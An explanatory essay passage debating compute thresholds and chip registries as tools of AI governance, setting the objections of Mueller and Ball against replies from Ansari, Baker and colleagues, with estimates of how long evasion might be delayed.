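Some critics think the whole approach is mistaken. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Milton Mueller argues that nobody can draw a clear line between AI and the rest of the digital economy, so attempts to govern AI separately are either unworkable or require "extraordinary centralizations of power". Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* treats AI as a general function of networked computers that has existed in primitive forms since the 1950s. Ansari, who supports hardware controls, calls this the strongest sceptical position.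 In Ansari's summary, governing AI computing would mean controlling all distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

Ball's objection is more practical. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually catches small companies that nobody meant to regulate. But if legislators raise the threshold, they miss small models that are now as capable as earlier large ones. Ball notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched GPT-4 on important tests within 18 months of its release. He accepts thresholds as a temporary way to identify the few largest developers, but he expects broader attempts at control to resemble the "War on Drugs" and push development out of sight. He wants governments to prepare for AI's effects instead.

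Mueller's argument is weak against a registry of specialised chips, because one company makes most of them and officials can count them without supervising ordinary computers. It gets stronger as the thresholds fall, and a rule that covered 24 good PCs in a school would come close to the general control of computing he warns about. The trade in smuggled chips gives Ball some support too, since dealers sprang up to serve the buyers that export controls had shut out. But the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because drugs are much easier to make in secret than advanced chips.

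Supporters of compute control reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Ansari argues that evasion only has to cost companies and private groups more than compliance, while evasion by states has to leave evidence that others can find later. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand the most advanced systems and build defences before everyone can make such systems, and they don't expect it to prevent violations indefinitely. They would limit intrusion by leaving small users alone, keeping companies' data confidential and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

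The reply is sound in principle, but the delay may be short. Smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in 2024, so export controls alone had not made evasion expensive. Distributed training roughly triples the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, one year of progress offsets that increase. If they become 50% more efficient each year, offsetting it takes about 2.7 years. The two years of training and each site that officials close add to the delay.

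Whether a delay of a few years is enough depends on what governments fear. If the danger is that a cheat will overtake everyone who complies, a slow and expensive run may be no threat, because the others can catch up once they learn of it. Barnett worries about models so dangerous that a single copy would be a catastrophe. Such a model might take 10,000 chips or more to train but only a few to run, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A delay helps against that danger only if governments use the time to prepare.
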